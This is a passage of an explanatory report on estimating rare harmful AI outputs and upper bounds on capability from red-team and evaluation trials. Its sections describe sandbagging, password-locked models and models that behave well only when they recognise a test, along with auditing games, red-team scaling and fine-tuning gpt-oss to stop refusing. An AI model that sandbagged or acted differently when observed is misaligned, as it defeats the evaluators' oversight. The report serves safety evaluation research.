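In four settings, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The events in those settings had to be fairly common for plain sampling to serve as a check. RareTrap also assumes that a prompt always gets the same response. Claude and GPT-5.4 answered with some randomness, which weakens the tests on them because a prompt could pass a level by luck.

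Splitting can also work within a single response. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals while it writes many responses to one prompt. They copy the unfinished responses that seem likely to turn harmful, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group of responses keeps its total weight. The estimate is unbiased however they group the responses, but a poor grouping makes it very noisy.

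Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each. For a request about illegal goods with a true rate of about 0.25%, Liu's method gave an average estimate of 0.31% and Angell's gave 0.57%. The other two requests they report had true rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, and plain sampling would have been about as precise as Liu's method for those. They also tested a much rarer event, with a probability of about one in 80,000, in a small story-writing model. The best version of Liu's method was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling in that test, and a version that grouped the responses at random was much worse.

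Levels also require a score that rises before the harm occurs, as response length does. For an agent that might delete a company's database, the only natural score is whether it deleted the database, so the evaluator has to invent an intermediate measure.

### Milestones for agent tasks

For long tasks, evaluators can use progress as the intermediate measure. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a dangerous task into milestones that an AI agent must pass in order. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, record how often it reaches the next, and multiply the success rates.

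Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts. In 100 full attempts, the evaluators have a 90% chance of seeing no success. They could instead run each part 100 times, which takes about the same amount of work, and multiply the three pass rates. The typical error of that estimate is about half the true rate, compared with three times the true rate for full attempts.

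The saving depends on every successful run passing through the milestones in order. An agent might do the steps in a different order, skip one, or find a route that the evaluators didn't think of. If half of its successes come from such routes, the estimate will be half the true rate, however many times the evaluators run each part. Højmark and colleagues found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the method underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating them.

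Højmark and colleagues found an even larger underestimate in a second method from Phuong and colleagues, intended for milestones that the agent never passes. An expert picks the most useful of several actions that the agent proposes, and the evaluators convert the amount of help the expert gave into a probability. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the conversion itself was flawed.

Even when the milestones are right, the conclusion from a record of failures depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after failing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all four in a row, which at that rate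 has about a one in 16,600 chance. The evaluators can then say that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 1% limit covers only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test can't show.

### Behaviour that the samples never reach

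Liu and colleagues measured how far off an estimate can be when the helper model is chosen for too narrow a target. They set up each method to estimate how often a story would be extremely toxic, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, which about one in 3,500 stories met, the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low because its samples came from a helper chosen for the most toxic stories. The best version of Liu and colleagues' method, which samples only from the original model, was off by about 1%. The researchers knew what they had left out in this experiment, but a developer whose helper never produces some kind of harm that the tested model can produce would see only a low estimate.

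Splitting can miss behaviour for a different reason. Suppose a model gives short, ordinary answers unless the prompt contains a certain password, which makes it write without end. No prompt partly triggers this behaviour, so the levels lead towards other prompts that get slightly longer answers. The estimates might be correct on average over an enormous number of evaluations, but nearly every individual estimate would miss the behaviour.

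For these reasons, Wu and Hilton describe importance sampling as at least as hard as finding an input that causes the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes methods that would estimate the probability without finding such an input. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features of a model are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling directly. But if the features always occur together, the chance is 1%, so the probability depends almost entirely on how they are related.

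Wu and Hilton tested a simpler version, which splits a model's internal activity into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than plain sampling but generally worse than importance sampling.

The Alignment Research Center is most interested in models that behave well in tests because they recognise them as tests. Such a model might make a mistake too rarely for any red team to see it. An estimate of how often it does so wouldn't need to be accurate to expose the model, as long as it was clearly higher than the estimate for a model with no intention of behaving differently outside tests. But in the center's experiments up to that point, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

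## When the trials differ from the attempts that matter

Every method so far assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the attempts the evaluator wants to bound, but the two often differ. Red-teamers write batches of similar prompts, work with weaker tools than later attackers will have, and may face a model that does worse in tests than it could. All of these can make the worst case look milder than it is, and more trials of the same kind won't fix that.

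Kaur shows that a clean test means little without some link between the trials and real use. Suppose a model gives harmful responses only to one kind of prompt, which the test almost never includes but most users send. The test will probably find no harmful responses, even though most users get them.

One way to apply test results to real use is to assume a limit on how much the two populations of prompts differ. If no kind of prompt is more than R times as common in real use as in the test, the harm rate in real use is at most R times the rate in the test. After 520 trials with no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57% for the test and, with an R of 20, 11% for real use.

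Evaluators rarely know R's value. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between those prompts and the real queries. So the benchmarks differ from ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

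### Similar prompts and step-by-step searches

For families of c similar prompts, the correction from survey statistics divides k by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where ρ is the agreement within a family. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between families. An evaluator can estimate ρ from the test itself.

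The correction can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, an average of 20 per prompt. With a ρ of 0.258, the divisor was 5.9, so the responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the effect varies widely between benchmarks. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, and its true margin of error was 3.05 times the margin calculated by treating all questions as independent. Dividing the number of questions by the square of that ratio gives the equivalent number of independent questions, so DROP's 9,622 questions were worth about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.1.

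After a clean test, the evaluator can't estimate ρ, because every score is the same. The evaluator has to estimate it from an earlier test or from a milder kind of harm that did occur. If ρ is 0.1, 520 clean prompts in families of 25 give as much information as about 153 independent ones, which raises the 95% upper limit on the harm rate from 0.57% to 1.9%.

That figure is approximate, because the divisor corrects the variance of an average, not the chance of a clean test. A more exact method assumes that harm rates vary between families according to a Beta distribution, which Feng and colleagues also used for success rates. With ρ = 0.1, the distribution's two parameters sum to 1/ρ − 1, or 9. The limit is then the average harm rate at which all the families would be clean 5% of the time, which is about 1.2%. The simple correction was too cautious here, but ignoring the families would have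 made the limit half what it should be.

The sample maximum depends on whether the highest scores come in clusters. Statisticians measure this clustering with the extremal index, a number between 0 and 1. According to *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020), the average size of a cluster of very high values is one divided by this index. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes a simple way to estimate the index, which is to divide the number of clusters by the number of values above a high threshold.

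Suppose 40 of 1,000 severity scores are above 80, and they all come from eight families of prompts. The extremal index is 8/40, or 0.2, so for estimating the maximum, the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. If users then make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one exceeds the sample maximum is 1,000/1,200, or 83%, compared with 50% if the trials had also been independent. The theory behind the extremal index was developed for values that follow one another in time, so applying it to families of prompts is an approximation.

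In some engineering problems, ignoring clusters makes the estimate too high, which errs on the side of safety. *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) calculates the largest load from the known distribution of single loads, and treating those loads as independent overestimates it. A red team works in the other direction, inferring the risk from the largest score it has seen, so the same mistake makes its estimate too low.

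Many automated attacks change a prompt slightly, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat, rather than sampling prompts at random. You can detect this from the order of the scores. In independent trials, the j-th trial has a 1/j chance of setting a new record, so 100 trials should set about five. A search that sets 30 is building on its earlier prompts, so its later scores depend on its earlier ones.

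The remedy is to count each search as one trial and use only its best score. Kaur counts a repeat as independent only if it restarts with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Suppose the highest score across ten searches of 100 prompts each is 60. The tank formula's 95% limit is 60.2 if the evaluator counts 1,000 trials, but 81 if they count ten. Even the higher limit applies only to searches of the same length by similar testers.

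### Testers weaker than the attackers

A red team may also fail because it is less capable than later attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues measured how much this matters by having language models attack one another. They retrained 22 attacking models not to refuse the task, then tested them against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs.

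For each pair, the researchers took 50 harmful requests and ran automated attacks that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 attempts per request. A separate judge decided which responses were harmful. If several attacks had been tried on a pair, the researchers used the highest success rate.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. To compare two models, they converted each score to its logit, as Zhou did with toxicity scores, and subtracted the target's from the attacker's. For a typical target, the fitted relation was

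log(success rate / (1 − success rate)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The formula gives a success rate of 31% of requests when the attacker and target are equally capable, 72% when the attacker has a gap of +1, and 7% when the gap is −1.

The researchers used the formula to forecast how well human red-teamers would do against future models, assuming that a person scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Forecast success rate for human testers |
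|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2.3% |

If the forecast is right, models will seem safer to human testers as the models become more capable, even if their safeguards don't improve. An attacker using a model that also scores 98% would still succeed on 31% of requests, so the testers' 2.3% would reflect their own limits more than the target's safety.

An evaluator can check for this by using attackers of several strengths. If the success rate is still rising with the strongest one, a stronger attacker would probably do better. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much more capable open model comes out.

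The forecasts for very capable targets are uncertain. With only 50 requests per pair, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. At a gap of −3.5, the formula gives a success rate of about 0.1%, but the researchers report only that rates beyond that point stayed below 20%. The forecast also leaves out four early Llama models that were much harder to attack than their scores implied. Human testers learn from each success, which a fixed test score doesn't capture.

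### Better elicitation changes the population

An attacker who uses better prompting, tools or training draws from a different population of attempts, rather than just drawing more times from the same one. A different prompt changes the probability of every word that follows. A tool such as a code interpreter lets the model check its work and correct mistakes, so it can finish tasks it would otherwise fail every time. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and therefore its response to every prompt. Trials run before these changes can't show what the model could do after them, just as captured tanks couldn't show how many tanks a factory would build after a refit.

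Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When the Naptime project gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A forecast for repeated attempts might have predicted the rise from 71% to 100%, but not the rise from 5% to 71%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how evaluators elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

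Letting a model work for longer can have a similar effect. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled human would take. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

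*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually gain more from a large amount of inference compute. A fixed compute limit can therefore understate capability more with each generation.

When a score is still rising as the token budget runs out, AISI treats it as a lower bound and recommends reporting the whole curve. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, so more tokens don't always help. But a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also make a score level off, in which case the plateau doesn't show the model's limit.

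Evaluators can also examine why the remaining trials failed. An attacker could easily fix a refusal, a crashed tool or an answer in the wrong format, so evaluators should fix these problems and rerun the trial, or count it as a success. Faulty reasoning about a hard technical point has no obvious fix. Evaluators can check whether their fixes work more generally by developing them on one set of tasks and measuring the results on another.

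### What fine-tuning did to gpt-oss

In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to stop it refusing and to improve its skills. For biology they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, and for cybersecurity they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

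On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluator could have run thousands of trials on the released model without seeing any sign of this capability, and every estimate based on those scores would have been far too low.

The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with others:

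- OpenAI's o3 did better on three of their four biology tests, and the fine-tuned model was one point ahead on the fourth. On four outside tests, the two were about equal on average.
- On those outside tests, the fine-tuned model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with web access.
- In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. No model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

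The comparison with open-weight models favours gpt-oss because the researchers didn't fine-tune the others. Training probably helped less in cybersecurity because gpt-oss already answered the questions without refusing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing its time badly.

Other ways to improve the cybersecurity results, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They considered this feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but thought it would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

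According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say an attacker might do better than they did, because they used small training sets and basic tools and didn't restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. OpenAI's o4-mini had trained on about twice as much biology data but did no better on biology tests, which suggests that restoring the documents wouldn't bring a quick gain.

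The experiment also used the methods of August 2025, and anyone who has downloaded gpt-oss can apply later ones to it.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether elicitation can overcome this, they build models that show a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. They measure the hidden ability using the password, then try to recover it without the password.

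*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods for eliciting abilities that models hide. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting recovered the hidden ability, even in models built to resist elicitation. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on these questions. On programming tasks, only further training (fine-tuning) worked on the resistant models. The paper recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

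A year later, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reported that, on password-locked models, a more precise form of steering did as well as fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning as a strong approach and the most widely used. The change in steering's results shows why a method's failure to elicit an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

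The researchers in those experiments knew which models were hiding something, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who didn't. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

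The methods differed greatly in how well they worked:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed one sandbagging model and raised suspicion of honest ones |
| Trying different prompts | Often improved honest models as much as sandbagging ones |
| Looking for signs of deception in internal activity | Pointed to one of the two sandbagging models, but gave false alarms |
| Training models not to refuse | Recovered no hidden ability |
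| Training on one correct answer to a different task | Worked on the model that underperformed broadly, but not on the one that did so on a single task |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Recovered the full hidden ability of both models |

The evaluators ran out of time to train on the one task where the second model was sandbagging, so the researchers established that result after the game.

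For an upper limit, recovering hidden ability matters more than knowing which model was hiding it. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved by 10 percentage points after training on a single answer, which made them look as if they had been. But someone estimating a worst case should use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers focus for now on removing sandbagging rather than detecting it.

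But success with two models out of two is limited evidence. By the same calculation as for a clean test, the method could fail on up to 78% of similar models at 95% confidence. Both models also came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to fix than models that deliberately underperform without such training.

The password doesn't necessarily reveal a model's full ability either. On a set of hacking challenges, the password raised one model's score by 13 percentage points, while training on a single correct answer raised it by about 35. An evaluator who treated the password score as the maximum would have underestimated the model's ability.

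Sandbagging also limits how much we can learn from more trials. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would show this in tests, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous but hides it in every test. A long series of clean trials can rule out only the second possibility. The chance that the model is dangerous then falls from 20% to 11%, and no further trials of that kind can lower it. Kaur argues more generally that if all the results depend on one choice by the model, that choice limits how much we can learn from them together.

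### Can elicitation establish an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. A model may also pick up a missing skill from information in its prompt, so failing every part of a dangerous task in testing doesn't show that it would fail later.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that an upper bound is possible in a narrower sense. It defines a capability evaluation as one that limits how badly particular models can score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. Barnett and Thiergart have in mind everything that anyone could ever get a model to do. Redwood's bound depends on several conditions:

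- The model and its environment stay the same between the evaluation and its use.
- The red team is more capable than the attackers it represents.
- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also does so on the tasks used to train it out of this.
- Underperforming earns the model a worse score in that training.
- The training then removes the underperformance.

The last three conditions don't apply if the developer can show that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging in the first place.

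A company that keeps its model on its own servers can roughly meet the condition of a fixed deployment if it prevents the model from being stolen and repeats the evaluation as prompting and tools improve. gpt-oss doesn't meet the condition, because OpenAI can't withdraw the weights when someone finds a better way to train them. Even for a closed model, falling prices let attackers afford larger token budgets, so an old evaluation can become too optimistic.

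Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse by people, because evaluators then only need to outperform the attackers. They think that current evaluations fall short of this, and that evaluators might not match a nation state. The results of Panfilov and colleagues suggest that numbers and skill aren't enough, because an attacker with access to a stronger model could do better than a larger team without one.

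The condition about training tasks is easy to violate. Redwood imagines ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If a model underperforms on only one of them, there is a 50% chance that this task will be in the test set, and training on the other tasks may not correct the underperformance. In the auditing game, training on other tasks didn't help with the model that underperformed on just one.

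Training can penalise underperformance only if someone can demonstrate or recognise a better answer. Both sides accept that this fails when a model's abilities exceed those of the people training it. Redwood adds that it can fail earlier, because models sometimes do best with strategies that people wouldn't use. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training such an agent to imitate people could make it worse at the tasks.

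The password experiments give some evidence that training removes underperformance, but they can only show that a method recovers abilities the researchers already know about. Redwood acknowledges this limit, and also that models built to underperform may do so differently from models that learn to underperform on their own.

A developer can avoid relying on training by arguing that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can come up with sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores fall below the trend for earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while answering harder ones. Redwood judged that models at the time could barely do the necessary reasoning. That argument weakens as models improve, and in the auditing game, the evaluators found no grounds for suspicion in the answers of one sandbagging model.

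The two positions are therefore close on misuse of a closed model by outsiders, where a strong red team that repeats its tests can justify a temporary upper bound. They differ more over a model that acts on its own. Redwood thinks training could still give a bound if its conditions hold, while Barnett and Thiergart expect such a model to use abilities that no evaluator has elicited. The password experiments can't settle this, because people chose which abilities to hide and already knew how to measure them.

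## A full estimate, worked through and reported

Suppose a developer expects users to make a million risky requests of a new model and wants to know how harmful the worst responses will be. The test results are invented so that we can compare the methods on the same numbers. The developer set the danger line at 80 before testing. Testers independently wrote 1,000 prompts and ran each once, and a judge scored the responses from 0 to 100. The two highest scores were 71 and 68, and 50 responses scored above 50. The testers read those 50, had them scored again, and found no mistakes.

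### Four methods on the same scores

The tank formula, m(1 + 1/k), gives an estimate of 71.07 for the true maximum, with a 95% upper limit of 71 × 20^(1/1,000), or 71.2. A developer who trusted this limit would conclude that the model can't score within eight points of the danger line.

The method that uses only the two highest scores gives an estimate of 2 × 71 − 68, or 74. Its 95% limit is 71 + 19 × 3, or 128, which rules out no possible score because the scale stops at 100.

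With 95% confidence and no assumption about the distribution, at most 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or 0.3%, of outputs score above 71, which is about 3,000 in a million. The chance that at least one of the next million scores above 71 is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or 99.9%. The 0.3% limit also applies to dangerous outputs, because no trial scored above 80. It would be the same if the highest score had been 79, because the limit doesn't depend on how far below 80 the scores fell.

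For the tail fit, the developer uses the 50 scores above a threshold of 50. Suppose the scale parameter σ is 6. The danger line is 30 points above the threshold, and 5% of outputs exceed the threshold, so the expected number above 80 in a million attempts is

1,000,000 × 0.05 × (1 + 30ξ/6)^(−1/ξ)

If ξ is −0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.5 and the exponent is 10, which gives about 49 dangerous outputs. If ξ is −0.2, the fitted tail ends exactly at 80, so the expression in brackets is zero and the estimate is zero. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential and gives about 337.

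| Method | Result | Assumption about high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tank formula | Maximum of 71.07, 95% limit 71.2 | As common as low ones |
| Two highest scores | Maximum of 74, 95% limit 128 | Evenly spread near the top |
| Order of the scores only | At most 0.3% of outputs above 71; 99.9% chance that the next million beat 71 | None |
| Tail fit, ξ = −0.2 | No outputs above 80 | Tail ends at 80 |
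| Tail fit, ξ = −0.1 | About 49 per million above 80 | Tail thins out towards 110 |
| Tail fit, ξ = 0 | About 337 per million above 80 | Exponential tail with no end |

### Why the narrowest answer is the least trustworthy

The tank formula's limit is only 0.2 points above the highest score. That margin allows for bad luck in the draw, but not for the possibility that scores aren't evenly spread. A method with a strong assumption can give a narrow answer because the assumption supplies most of the information.

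Here the data contradict the assumption. If scores were evenly spread up to 71, about 296 of the 1,000 would be above 50, but only 50 were. The top two scores would typically be 0.07 points apart, but they were three points apart.

A developer can also test the limit by splitting the trials at random into two halves. In any split, the half without the 71 has a highest score of at most 68, so its 95% limit is at most 68.4. The 71 in the other half exceeds that limit.

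The limit would do even worse after release. Even with ξ = −0.2, the value in the table most favourable to the developer, about 109 of the next million outputs would score above 71.2.

A wide estimate can still be unreliable, and the limit of 128 depends on a single three-point difference. The 0.3% bound is the most reliable of these results because it assumes only that the trials are independent and resemble later use.

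### What 50 scores can say about the tail

The three tail fits lead to very different decisions, but we can't distinguish them with this test. If the best estimate of ξ is −0.1, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.13, so both −0.2 and 0 are within one standard error. The 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.15. At the upper end, the forecast rises to about 1,200 dangerous outputs per million. At the lower end, a σ of 6 would put the endpoint below 71, which is inconsistent with the sample. In a real fit, σ would change along with ξ.

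| ξ | Chance that 1,000 trials include no score above 80 | Score that one output in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100% | 77 |
| −0.1 | 95% | 90 |
| 0 | 71% | Above 100 |

A test with no dangerous outputs is the most likely result in all three cases. The chance of at least one score above 71 in 1,000 trials is 11%, 49% and 78% respectively, so the observed maximum would not be very surprising under any of the three values.

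It would take about 10,000 trials here to reach Zhou's minimum of 500 scores above the threshold, and more than 14,000 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ξ of −0.1 from zero.

Whether the developer needs to know ξ depends on how many dangerous outputs it can accept. If a second safeguard makes 5,000 in a million tolerable, the 0.3% bound (3,000 in a million) is enough and the tail fit is unnecessary. If the developer can accept only ten in a million, it would have to establish from the fit that ξ is about −0.14 or lower, and 50 scores are too few for that. Lowering the simple bound to ten in a million would take about 300,000 trials with no score above 80.

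The developer could fairly report that no response scored above 80, that the true share of responses above 80 could be as high as 0.3%, and that a tail fit was too uncertain to lower that limit. These results would not justify reporting a maximum of 71.2.

### What to report

These numbers mean little to anyone who doesn't know how the developer got them. A useful report would cover at least seven things:

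| Item | What to state | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The requests, users and settings that the claim covers | One million single requests like the test prompts |
| Scale | The judge, its instructions, the danger line, and checks on top scores | 0 to 100, line fixed at 80 in advance, top 50 responses reread and rescored |
| Dependence | How many prompts are variants of one another, or build on earlier replies | 1,000 separately written prompts, one response each |
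| Elicitation effort | Prompting, tools, token budget and further training | Released model with default settings and no further training |
| Method | The formula, any threshold, and the methods tried and dropped | Bound from the order of the scores, with a tail fit above 50 as a supplement |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the result to hold, and the evidence for it | Users ask for similar things, and the model doesn't underperform in tests |
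| What would overturn it | Results or changes that would make the developer withdraw the claim | A confirmed score above 80 at a rate over 0.3%, a new tool, or better elicitation |

Some of these entries can change the answer a lot. If the 1,000 prompts were 40 families of 25 variants, with an agreement of 0.1 within each family, they would count as only about 294 independent prompts, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 1%.

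The entry on methods matters because someone could try all four and publish only the tank estimate, the most reassuring result. Fixing the main method and the danger line before testing prevents this. Even well-intentioned developers revise their danger lines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold changes, readers can compare results over time only if the developer reports them against both the old and new thresholds.

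Developers already disclose some details of elicitation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' practices with the EU code and recorded flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, as well as results from five attempts per task in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Such details help readers judge whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, although a determined attacker could make far more than five attempts.

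The European Commission's code also requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples show what a test was like but rarely include the worst case. Five random responses from the 1,000 would have a 0.5% chance of including the one that scored 71. The code separately requires signatories to provide particular runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and the highest-scoring responses should qualify.

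### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

A checklist makes assumptions visible, but a developer could fill it in and release the model even if nobody believed the entries. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development, and some kinds of deployment, would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

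For existing models, they list three main assumptions: evaluators have considered every important way the model could cause harm, the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and the testers have drawn out the model's full capability. The second assumption requires that a model that fails the test would also fail at the dangerous task, so the argument doesn't hold if the model could complete the dangerous task by another route. In the worked example, the developer would have to show that a response scoring 71 is too weak to help someone cause serious harm.

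Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does, leaving enough time to notice them and stop. They think developers can't yet justify this, because nobody can predict the size of the gap, or whether there will be one.

Barnett and Thiergart also don't see how a developer could currently justify the assumption of full elicitation for a model that acts on its own. Taken literally, their rule would therefore stop development of any high-risk model whose safety case depends on such tests. People who think the risk is still small will find this too strict. Barnett and Thiergart would still have developers run evaluations that rest on assumptions the developers can't justify, but not use the results to argue that a model is safe.

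The proposal also depends on reviewers having something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready to support it. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

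The statistical part of a claim is easier to check. If the developer says that at most 0.3% of outputs exceed 71, a reviewer can run another 1,000 trials of the same kind. Ten scores above 71 would be strong evidence against the claim, since a true rate of 0.3% would produce that many only about 0.1% of the time. But more trials of this kind wouldn't show whether an attacker could get higher scores by retraining the model.

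### Safety margins for what the tests missed

The EU code's safety margin is meant to cover this kind of gap. Besides under-elicitation, it must account for how accurate similar assessments have been, how capabilities might improve after the assessment, and whether people might get round the safeguards.

In the worked example, the highest score is nine points below the danger line, but under-elicitation could easily lower scores by that much. If better prompting or further training raised every score by ten points, the highest score in the same test would be 81, one point above the line. Over a million attempts, the expected number of dangerous outputs would rise from 0 to about 206 if ξ is −0.2, from 49 to 867 if it is −0.1, and from 337 to 1,784 if it is zero.

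The developer could not have calculated the ten-point figure from any of the four formulas, because all the trials used the weaker elicitation. They would have to measure it, for example by retraining the model and rerunning some of the prompts. Assuming a uniform rise is also a simplification, since retraining gpt-oss raised some scores far more than others.

The code doesn't prescribe a statistical method for setting the margin or require a numerical estimate of the risk. Signatories may describe a risk as "moderate" or place it in a table of likelihood and impact. But they must give the AI Office details of the margin and of the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, or if something like a new tool or a larger computing budget materially changes what the model can do, they must update their report. For their most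 capable models, they generally have to update it at least every six months.

A developer could still calculate a margin from the accuracy of its past estimates, which the code mentions. Suppose the developer has made 19 earlier estimates of a worst case and later found, through stronger testing, how far each fell short. If the next estimate resembles the earlier ones, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its shortfall will be the largest of the 20. Adding the largest earlier shortfall to the new estimate would therefore cover the new shortfall with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives the chance of beating the sample maximum, but here it is applied to whole evaluations instead of single trials.

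Few developers are likely to have 19 comparable cases, and a new generation of models may not resemble the last. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of accurate forecasts, and that there might not be enough generations of models to establish one before models become dangerous.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer calculated its margin or chose it by judgement, because the full details go to the AI Office and the code commits developers to publishing only summaries, where necessary. For both Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss, the main public argument was a comparison with another model. The gap between two models can serve as a margin, but its size depends on which model the developer picks, not on the number of trials or the spread of the scores.

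The code allows a similar shortcut. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher than those of a model already judged safe, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The code again requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but doesn't define how wide that is. Comparing the two models' highest scores would be a poor way to meet this condition. If the models were equally dangerous and testers ran 1,000 trials on each, the new model would have a 50% chance of getting the lower highest score. Comparing how often each model scores above a fixed threshold would use more of the data.

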